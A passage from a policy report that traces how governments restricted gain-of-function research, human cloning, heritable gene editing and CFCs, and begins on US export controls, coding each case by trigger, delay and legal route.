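Officials in 2020 also already had a policy. The earlier pause was meant to give the government time to write one, and HHS had been using its framework for two years when the pandemic began. The NIH's position was that the Wuhan project had not met the criteria of either the pause or the framework, which implied that the rules had not failed. Governments also badly needed virologists during the emergency, but this explanation is harder to test because no official is likely to have written it down as a reason for inaction.

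Party politics does not explain the delay very well. Donald Trump was president when the NIH lifted the pause in 2017 and for the first year of the pandemic, but he ordered a halt only in his second term. Members of Congress tried to act sooner with a bill in the 2021–22 session that would have banned federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the next session, but it did not become law.

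The Biden administration chose closer oversight. Its May 2024 policy expanded the list of pathogens that required review. It also merged the rules on research that could be misused with the 2017 framework, and kept that framework's department-level review of the riskiest work. Institutions had a year to prepare, but the policy never took full effect.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the month the new rules were due to start, Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy, refused any applications due after that day for such research, and announced that it would suspend existing funding. A second notice followed on 18 June. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), the notice's definition covered work that made any infectious agent or toxin more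 harmful or more transmissible, so the restriction was no longer limited to three groups of viruses.

Drawing up the list caused a dispute inside the NIH. In a post reproduced by OncoDaily, the agency said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not dangerous. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension.

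The NIH halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese-language news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy against pandemics. Memoli's decision to pause everything that might qualify may partly explain this.

A permanent policy did not come until 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research and for the creation of mirror organisms. Projects that might fall into a banned category need a recommendation from a new independent review body. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

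Privately funded gain-of-function research remains legal, and according to a footnote, stopping all of it would require a new statute. But institutions that accept federal life-science money must now report their privately funded work every year. A funding condition can therefore give the government information about experiments it does not fund, but not the power to forbid them.

The objections resemble those of 2014, except that some people now raise opposing ones together. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending largely on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was intended to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according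 to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The agencies' 120-day deadline for sending guidance to institutions passed on 17 November 2026. Later that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. By then the suspension had lasted about a year and a half.

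### Coding the two halts

| Entry | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | Weak: flu researchers had already halted H5N1 work themselves | Weak: the government had stopped similar work in 2014 |
| Trigger | The CDC's anthrax disclosure, June 2014 | COVID-19, early 2020, on the likeliest reading |
| First binding act | White House pause, 17 October 2014 | Executive order, 5 May 2025 |
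| Legal route | Funding pause | Funding pause, followed by a funding ban |
| Exemptions | Private work; projects judged urgent | Private work |
| End | 19 December 2017 | Still in force in late November 2026 |

The 2014 pause was clearly abrupt, with a lag of four months and no notice. It is weaker evidence about technologies thought unstoppable, because supporters argued that the research was valuable rather than that nobody could stop it, and much of the work depended on a single government's money.

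The 2025 suspension also came without notice, but it fails the twelve-month test if COVID-19 was the trigger. Counting instead from Trump's return to office in January 2025, three and a half months before the suspension, is too generous, because almost any policy a new president adopts in the first year would then count as abrupt.

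## Criminal bans: human cloning and heritable gene editing

A criminal ban applies to private laboratories, which a funding pause leaves free to continue, as the pause on gain-of-function research did. Several governments wanted to make human cloning a crime after February 1997, when a cloned sheep, Dolly, made it seem possible to clone a person.

The Observer broke the story on 23 February. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's genes, from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe. The egg developed as if a sperm had fertilised it, and another ewe carried the lamb, Dolly, to term. Dolly was in effect a younger identical twin of the ewe whose cell was used. Biologists had worked with nuclei from embryos and fetuses for over 40 years, but according to the National Bioethics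 Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, nobody had fully succeeded with a cell from an adult mammal.

The technique has two possible uses in people. In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor would place the cloned embryo in a woman's womb to produce a child. In *therapeutic cloning*, researchers would grow the embryo in a dish for a few days and then destroy it to obtain stem cells, which might repair a patient's damaged tissue. Arlidge's *Cloning* (1997) reports that Wilmut ruled out copying people but defended the medical use. Most of the later legal trouble arose because both uses start with the same embryo and differ only in what people then do with it.

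### From Dolly to the British ban

| Date | Event | Days after the Dolly story |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1997 | President Clinton bans federal funding for human cloning | 9 |
| 9 June 1997 | Clinton sends Congress a bill against cloning a person | 106 |
| 12 January 1998 | The Council of Europe opens a protocol against human cloning for signature | 323 |
| 1 March 2001 | The protocol takes effect in the first countries to ratify it | 1,467 |
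| 15 November 2001 | The High Court in London finds a gap in British law | 1,726 |
| 4 December 2001 | The UK makes reproductive cloning a crime | 1,745 |

The first act was quick partly because it interrupted no known federally funded work. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, told reporters that as far as he knew no federally funded scientist was trying to clone people. He wanted to close loopholes in the existing limits on embryo research. His directive banning federal funding took effect at once, but he could only ask private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium.

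The bioethics commission reported that June. It judged any attempt to clone a child unsafe and recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. It also recommended that the law not restrict the cloning of animals, cells and DNA. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), Clinton asked Congress to pass the legislation promptly, but Congress never passed it.

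In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, introduced a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only countries that ratify it, and the first five took until 2001 to do so. Britain and Germany never signed, but The Independent reported that both, along with Spain and Denmark, already had laws against cloning people when the Dolly story broke.

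A British Act of 1990 banned creating or using a human embryo without a licence, and the licensing authority had decided never to license reproductive cloning. But the Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and the method used to clone Dolly involves no fertilisation. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, took the government to court. On 15 November 2001 the judge agreed that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, so anyone could legally clone a person in Britain. Within hours an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, told the BBC that he planned to come to Britain for cloning research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain rushes to close legal loophole on human cloning*.

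The government introduced a bill six days after the ruling. In the Commons debate (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*), the health minister Hazel Blears justified the hurry by pointing to people overseas who intended to come to Britain, and to news from America the previous week, when the company Advanced Cell Technology announced a cloned human embryo that had reached six cells. UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) came into force on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. It set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for placing in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation.

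MPs complained that the bill did not cover an embryo placed in an animal or an artificial womb. Blears admitted that the government might have to revisit this if it lost its appeal. The government won in January 2002, according to Mayor's *UK Court of Appeal agrees CNR clones are embryos*, so the gap that had prompted the Act would have closed within about two months even without the Act. A 2008 Act replaced the emergency law with a broader rule that allowed doctors to implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, apart from a possible exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. This also outlawed heritable gene editing.

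### Predictions that nobody could stop it

The evidence that people thought a technology unstoppable is stronger for human cloning than for recombinant DNA or gain-of-function research. In 1997 the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that if human cloning was possible at all, it "cannot be prevented" from happening somewhere, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Cloning Controversy*. Orlando Weekly's *The immoral of the cloning story* quotes Steen Willadsen, a pioneer of animal cloning, who within a year of the Dolly story called the first human clone "just a matter of time". Late in 2001 Alan Colman of PPL Therapeutics, the company that helped create Dolly, told reporters, "I think it is inevitable, unfortunately," and gave it about five years, according to Dawn's *Cloning may be a question of when, not if*.

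The most useful evidence is a London newspaper's survey of 32 eminent British scientists, apparently from 2000, which the NZ Herald reprinted. More than half expected somebody to attempt reproductive cloning within 20 years if researchers could overcome the technical and safety problems. The director of a London fertility unit, who asked not to be named, said that the equipment was simple and cheap, and that cloning was "unstoppable" and would happen whether people approved or not.

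Harold Varmus, who ran the NIH, disagreed, calling the scenarios people feared "extremely unlikely" in the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*. Some of the predictions also came with a large condition. MIT Technology Review's *Cloning Can’t Be Stopped* predicted that society would accept cloning as it had accepted test-tube babies, but only "if made medically safe".

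Most of these people meant that somebody, somewhere, would clone a person. They did not deny that a country could ban cloning, and several mentioned that Britain already had. The British Act therefore does not prove them wrong, but the lack of a verified birth of a clone counts against them, since Colman's five years and the survey's twenty both passed long ago. The Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, were organising to clone people within a month of the Dolly news, according to Discover's *A Clone of One's Own*. In December 2002 their company announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced any evidence.

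### Why Congress never passed a ban

Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning a child, but members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The House voted to ban both in July 2001, by 265–162, and again in February 2003, by 241–155. The Senate passed neither the House bill nor a rival bill that would have banned only cloning a child.

Supporters of the full ban regarded a cloned embryo as a human life, so they objected that the narrower bill would let scientists create such lives and then make it a crime not to destroy them. They also argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Their opponents replied that a ban on implantation was enough, and that the full ban would send scientists to prison for research that might lead to treatments for diabetes or Parkinson's disease.

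A compromise would have banned cloning babies, which both sides opposed, and left the question of embryo research for later. But opponents of that research would have had to accept it and give up their best means of stopping it, the public's horror at cloned babies. Each side preferred no law to the other's. Waiting also seemed safe, because nobody could yet clone a person and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed in 1998 that anyone who tried would need its permission.

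Britain avoided this deadlock because both houses of Parliament had already voted by large majorities, in the winter of 2000–01, to allow stem cell research on embryos, and Blears limited her bill to banning implantation.

The same dispute blocked a United Nations treaty. France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, but a group of countries led by the United States and Costa Rica insisted on banning research cloning too. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain and China both voted against it and continued to allow research cloning. The declaration gave opponents of such research a text to cite, but the General Assembly never adopted the narrower treaty,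 which nearly every government could have accepted.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. News broke on 26 November 2018, according to the Science History Institute, that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to make them resistant to HIV. *Gene-edited babies* (Hasson and Darnovsky, 2018) called his actions reckless and objected that one scientist had pre-empted a public decision.

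Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty of their own. Within days of the news, officials ordered He to stop. Prosecutors charged him with illegal medical practice, a general offence, and on 30 December 2019, 399 days after the news, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that the court also fined him 3 million yuan and that he and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. In December 2020 China's legislature made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, with effect from 1 March 2021.

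The United States had restricted heritable gene editing before He Jiankui's experiment, without making it a crime. In April 2015 a Chinese team published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. That June the House added a clause to the FDA's spending bill. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) describes the clause as barring the agency from spending money to evaluate such work. A version of it became law on 18 December.

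This funding restriction also stops private companies, because a US clinic needs the FDA's permission to try an experimental treatment on people, and the clause forbids the agency even to accept the application. Congress has to renew the clause every year. The House passed the latest version on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*).

### New pressure from start-ups

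In August 2025 Manhattan Project became the first company to announce publicly that it intended to make gene-edited babies, NPR (2025) reported. Its founder, Cathy Tie, is He Jiankui's former partner. A rival, Preventive, then raised $30 million to study how to do it safely, the largest known investment in the field according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive might work in countries where embryo editing is legal. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that Preventive denied working towards a baby and described its research as pre-clinical.

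Tie's first venture stopped work at the end of 2025, and she launched another, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, describes her plan to try to get round the federal prohibitions through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. By September the company was trying to show that the benefits of editing disease genes could outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

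Kleeman (2026) profiles Tie under the headline quotation "There is no way to stop this". Tie has an obvious commercial interest in people believing this, unlike Colman, who regretfully called human cloning inevitable. The technique also isn't ready. A recent experiment avoided the extensive damage of earlier attempts but still caused unintended changes and mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells do not all carry the same edits (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

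### Coding the bans

| Entry | US cloning funds | UK cloning Act | US embryo editing | China's new crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | Weak: the clear statements came later | Strong: the survey of about 2000 | Weak | Weak |
| Trigger | Dolly story, 23 February 1997 | Court ruling, 15 November 2001 | First edited embryos, April 2015 | He's babies, 26 November 2018 |
| First binding act | Directive, 4 March 1997 | Act, 4 December 2001 | Spending law, 18 December 2015 | Amendment in force, 1 March 2021 |
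| Legal route | Funding ban | Criminal ban | Ban on accepting trial applications | Criminal ban |
| Exemptions | Private work | Research embryos | Research without a pregnancy | Research without a pregnancy |
| End | Not lifted | Replaced by a broader ban in a 2008 Act | Renewed yearly | Still in force |

Clinton's ban is the fastest of the four but arguably not a restriction under the coding rule, since he knew of nobody who would otherwise have carried on. The British Act more plausibly counts as a restriction, because Antinori had at least announced plans. It is abrupt if the court ruling was the trigger, but the lag is almost five years if measured from Dolly, and ministers had promised such a law in August 2000, so a count should flag the case. The American clause on embryo editing took eight months and counts as abrupt if the April paper prompted it, which the timing suggests but does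 not prove. China's new criminal offence took more than two years, which is too slow to count.

### Did the bans work?

Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, there is no verified human clone. The bans may explain this, or it may be because cloning seldom works and few people want it.

The Roslin team made 277 reconstructed eggs to produce Dolly. Another cloned ewe panted constantly because her lungs had not developed properly, and the researchers put her down within weeks. Wilmut asked who would be responsible for a child born in that condition, according to Geneimprint's *Dolly Was Lucky*. Demand for human cloning was also weak. MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* observed that few people could think of good reasons for it. The most likely customers were infertile couples, and most of them could use donated eggs or sperm instead.

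Places without a ban help separate the two explanations. Israel, Australia, China and most European countries had prohibited human cloning, Time reported, but the United States had not, and it had many private fertility clinics. Science Musings' *Cloning humans* predicted that entrepreneurs would find a jurisdiction that allowed it. If the law had been the main obstacle, somebody should have produced a human clone in one of these places by now.

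The American ban on three-person IVF, which uses a donor's egg to avoid mitochondrial disease, has sent patients abroad. STAT found in 2026 that clinics in countries with little regulation now routinely offer the procedure to foreign patients. Nothing similar has happened with cloning, probably more because of its failure rate and lack of customers than because of the bans.

The bans left animal cloning legal, but nobody cloned a monkey by Dolly's method until Chinese researchers did so around the end of 2017. The bans may still have kept the failure rate high by discouraging practice on human embryos. They may also have added to the stigma. According to BioEdge, no reputable scientist would publicly endorse reproductive cloning ten years after Dolly, though scientists usually cited safety as the reason.

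There is better evidence that the law matters for gene editing, because people who want to do it are planning around the law. Tie would not need state laws if federal law were not an obstacle. An Endpoints News reporter, in a column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, heard from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but won't say so publicly, and thought He Jiankui's imprisonment was on their minds. But He Jiankui went ahead despite the ministry's rules, and the risk of harming a child would deter most doctors even without a law. That deterrent will weaken if Preventive develops a safe method with its $30 million.

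## Phase-out by treaty: CFCs and the ozone layer

Unlike human cloning, which had no industry when governments banned it, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had a large one. Two chemists warned in June 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer, and rich countries stopped making almost all of them at the start of 1996, more than 21 years later.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap and neither burn nor poison people, unlike the refrigerants they replaced. By 1938 Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, had 15% of the refrigerant market, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) lists later uses including air conditioning, foam insulation and cleaning electrical parts. But in the mid-1970s more than half of the CFCs in the United States went into spray cans. By 1972 the world was making about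 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what became of CFCs after people released them. The gases hardly react with anything and barely dissolve in water, so nothing near the ground removes them. They drift upwards for years until, some 20 to 40 kilometres up, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

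- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in two reactions. First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. Then a loose oxygen atom pulls that oxygen atom off the chlorine, and the two form ordinary oxygen. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it drifts back down and rain washes it out.

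Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If emissions continued at the 1972 rate, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. The damage would keep growing for a while after emissions stopped, because CFCs already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. Governments that waited for measurable harm would therefore act late, but in 1974 they had only a calculation to act on.

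### Could anything replace them?

Manufacturers disputed the theory and argued that most uses of CFCs had no adequate substitute, which was wrong for spray cans. In the US, the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) shared responsibility for CFCs. When they proposed a phase-out in 1977, the CPSC estimated that it would affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers Americans bought each year. Most of the others already used different propellants.

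The argument was stronger for refrigerators. A replacement had to boil at the right temperature without being flammable or poisonous, and ideally it would work in existing equipment. DuPont began looking for one in the 1970s but had largely given up by the early 1980s. Any substitute would have cost more, and nobody had to buy it.

The manufacturers' claim that CFCs were hard to replace is different from a claim that governments couldn't stop their use. It is closer to the argument that a technology is too valuable to give up, and is a fairly weak version of it. Visionlearning's statement that the commercial success of CFCs "seemed unstoppable" describes sales, in hindsight. In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were endangering health by depleting ozone. The company probably would not have made that promise if it had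 believed CFCs were unstoppable.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

American regulators took almost four years to act on the 1974 paper, and for part of that time they lacked a suitable law. Early in 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission noted that the EPA was planning to regulate CFC propellants under the "newly-enacted Toxic Substances Control Act", which Congress had passed the previous autumn. The FDA and EPA had already announced a phase-out in October 1976, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

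Before the agencies banned CFC sprays, an August 1977 regulation required a warning label on them from 20 February 1978, according to a copy of the 1978 aerosol rule at the Reagan Library (2024). The label does not count as a restriction because it did not stop anyone from making or selling the sprays. The agencies issued the ban on 17 March 1978 (Federal Register, 1993). Sweden had announced the first national ban on 23 January, and Oregon had passed a state ban in 1975 that did not take effect until 1977.

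Companies had seven months' notice. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) set out three steps:

- from 15 October 1978, nobody could make CFCs for most aerosols;
- from 15 December, nobody could make the sprays;
- from 15 April 1979, nobody could ship existing stocks across state lines.

Shops could sell whatever they had left. The ban exempted some inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides and sprays for aircraft maintenance.

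The agencies left refrigerators and air conditioners for later. In April 1980 the EPA announced that it intended to freeze all American CFC production at the 1979 level, and in October it published an outline of further rules. The Reagan administration, which took office three months later, did not pursue the rules. The uses of CFCs that were harder to replace therefore came under a binding rule ten years after aerosols, which had been regulated within four years of the warning.

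### From the ozone hole to the end of production

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station had fallen by about a third in the southern spring. This was the *ozone hole*, which nobody had predicted. Governments were already negotiating and had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier, but it committed them only to cooperate on research and did not require any cuts.

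| Event | Years after the 1974 paper | Years after the ozone hole paper |
|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, March 1978 | 3.7 | – |
| Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| DuPont announces it will stop making CFCs, March 1988 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| US rules to carry out the protocol, August 1988 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Protocol takes effect, January 1989 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| London: rich countries agree to end production by 2000, June 1990 | 16.0 | 5.1 |
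| Copenhagen: they move the date to 1996, November 1992 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Production ends in rich countries, January 1996 | 21.5 | 10.6 |

The restriction was not abrupt, whichever starting point is used. The aerosol ban came almost three years after the twelve-month limit, and it took 17 months even when counted from the agencies' announcement of October 1976. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months after formal negotiations began, which was quick for a treaty, but their signatures did not bind companies. The first binding restrictions after the ozone hole paper were the American rules of August 1988, more than three years later.

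Governments moved fastest when they tightened the existing treaty. In early February 1992 NASA reported high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern hemisphere. Within about ten days President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop CFC production by the end of 1995, and the treaty's members agreed to the same date that November. This should not count as a separate restriction, because every company affected was already required to stop by 2000. But it suggests that governments can move much faster once they have an agreement to amend.

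| Entry | US aerosol ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | Weak: other propellants were already on sale | Weak: companies called CFCs hard to replace, not impossible to ban |
| Trigger | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 |
| First binding act | Federal rule, 17 March 1978 | US rules, August 1988 |
| Legal route | Product regulation | Treaty, carried out through national rules |
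| Exemptions | Essential sprays; all uses outside spray cans | Chemical feedstocks; some medical uses; extra time for poorer countries |
| End | Overtaken by the full phase-out | Still in force |

### How the treaty works

The protocol began with a modest target and a long timetable. It froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of a fifth from 1993 and half from 1998. Companies in the first countries to sign had eleven years' notice of the deepest cut. Halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze from 1992. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the United States and 22 other countries as the first signatories.

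Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an *adjustment*, which they adopt by a vote that binds all of them without national ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members made six sets of adjustments between 1990 and 2007, according to a chronology in the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

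The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 scientific assessment. Delegates therefore arrive at meetings with an already agreed account of the ozone layer.

Other provisions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, stop selling CFCs to them. They also had to refuse some products from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep its factories running would have had few places to sell their output. Without these rules, a ban in some countries would have encouraged manufacturers to move to the others.

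Poorer countries that used little CFC per person could delay each step by ten years. China and India still stayed out, because they did not want to pay for new technology for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. They joined after the London meeting of 1990 set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer members' costs of switching. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) puts the largest replenishment, agreed in 2023, at just under $1 billion. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

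### Substitutes, science or diplomacy

A common explanation for the treaty's success is commercial. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and with its laboratories it could expect to do well selling newer, more expensive chemicals. American producers had also lost most of their aerosol business in 1978, while their European rivals kept theirs. If more rules were coming, the American companies preferred a treaty that bound everybody. In 1986 the industry's lobby group accepted that some international limit was reasonable, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

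The dates don't fit well with the claim, made by some, that DuPont supported a ban because it had a replacement to sell. In 1987 DuPont had no substitute on the market for the main refrigerant. In early March 1988, six months after the Montreal signing, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

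WMO's 2022 assessment also credits the protocol's controls with stimulating the development of replacements, first HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then HFCs, which do almost none. DuPont likewise let its research on substitutes lapse when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Still, governments would have found it much harder to act if DuPont, the largest producer, had insisted that refrigerators would stop working without CFCs. They needed a believable promise of substitutes, which may be harder to obtain for AI.

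Scientific evidence explains the later cuts better than the first. In November 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, yet the EPA's planned production freeze never took effect. Negotiators in the mid-1980s had less alarming figures, because newer models had reduced the estimate to a few per cent. The ozone hole revived the issue, but when delegates signed in Montreal, NASA's research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to find its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that governments had accepted real costs to avert an unproven danger. By the London meeting scientists had established that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, and governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

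Diplomats also had to decide who would bear the cost. In early 1985 the United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, as the Americans already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its companies were not fully using. Each side's proposal would have cost it very little. The eventual treaty limited the total amount of CFCs and let each country choose which uses to cut. That compromise, together with the trade limits and the fund, probably best explains why every country eventually joined, but it does not explain why the main producing countries wanted cuts at all. The ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes are both more convincing explanations for that, but they emerged within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

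### Cheating and legal leaks

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The worst known breach involved CFC-11, a gas manufacturers use to make foam. In May 2018 scientists reported that emissions of it had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says its investigators found "massive illegal use" in China's polyurethane foam industry (EIA, 2021). In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell substantially, but the World Meteorological Organization could not determine in its 2022 assessment whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

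Foam makers cheated even though legal substitutes existed, presumably because CFC-11 was cheaper. They could do so because a foam workshop is small and easy to hide, the kind of case in which Sandberg's review suggests a ban would fail. Scientists detected the cheating from thousands of kilometres away by measuring the excess CFC-11 in the air. This was possible because CFC-11 lasts for decades and mixes around the globe, whereas few banned activities leave such evidence. The monitoring network still has large gaps, and in November 2026 members discussed new stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but reached no decision on either.

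A legal exemption in the treaty may now be harming the ozone layer more than violations are. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the real share is higher in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. If the share stays that high, the ozone layer will fully recover about seven years later, around 2073, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*. Treaty members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, IISD reported.

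HFCs, used as substitutes for CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added them to the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all the countries bound by the amendment have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

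The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

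Between 2006 and 2022, the official projected date for ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere to return to its pre-1980 level moved from 2049 to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to revised models and partly to emissions, including gas leaking from old equipment that manufacturers had made and sold legally.

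The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, attributed this to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, which trapped the very cold air that ozone destruction needs. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been as abundant in the air as they were in 2000.

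## Export controls that take effect at once: encryption, chips and minerals

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. An American official can restrict an export with a telephone call, whereas a binding limit on CFC production took more than three years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The United States has used export controls on encryption software and AI chips, and China has used them on minerals that electronics makers need.

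### How officials act without a new law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter looks up the item and the destination to see whether a sale needs a licence. Even an unlisted item may need one if the exporter knows it is intended for a restricted use, such as in a Chinese supercomputer. For some destinations BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which makes the licence requirement close to a ban.

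Congress passed the current export control statute in 2018, and BIS can change the rules under it without new legislation. Most federal agencies must propose a rule, invite comments and then defend the result in court if somebody sues. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of these requirements, though the president must tell two congressional committees about changes in advance. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which binds companies before BIS collects comments. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) shows that the agency used this form for its main chip rule in October 2022 and for the successor a year later.

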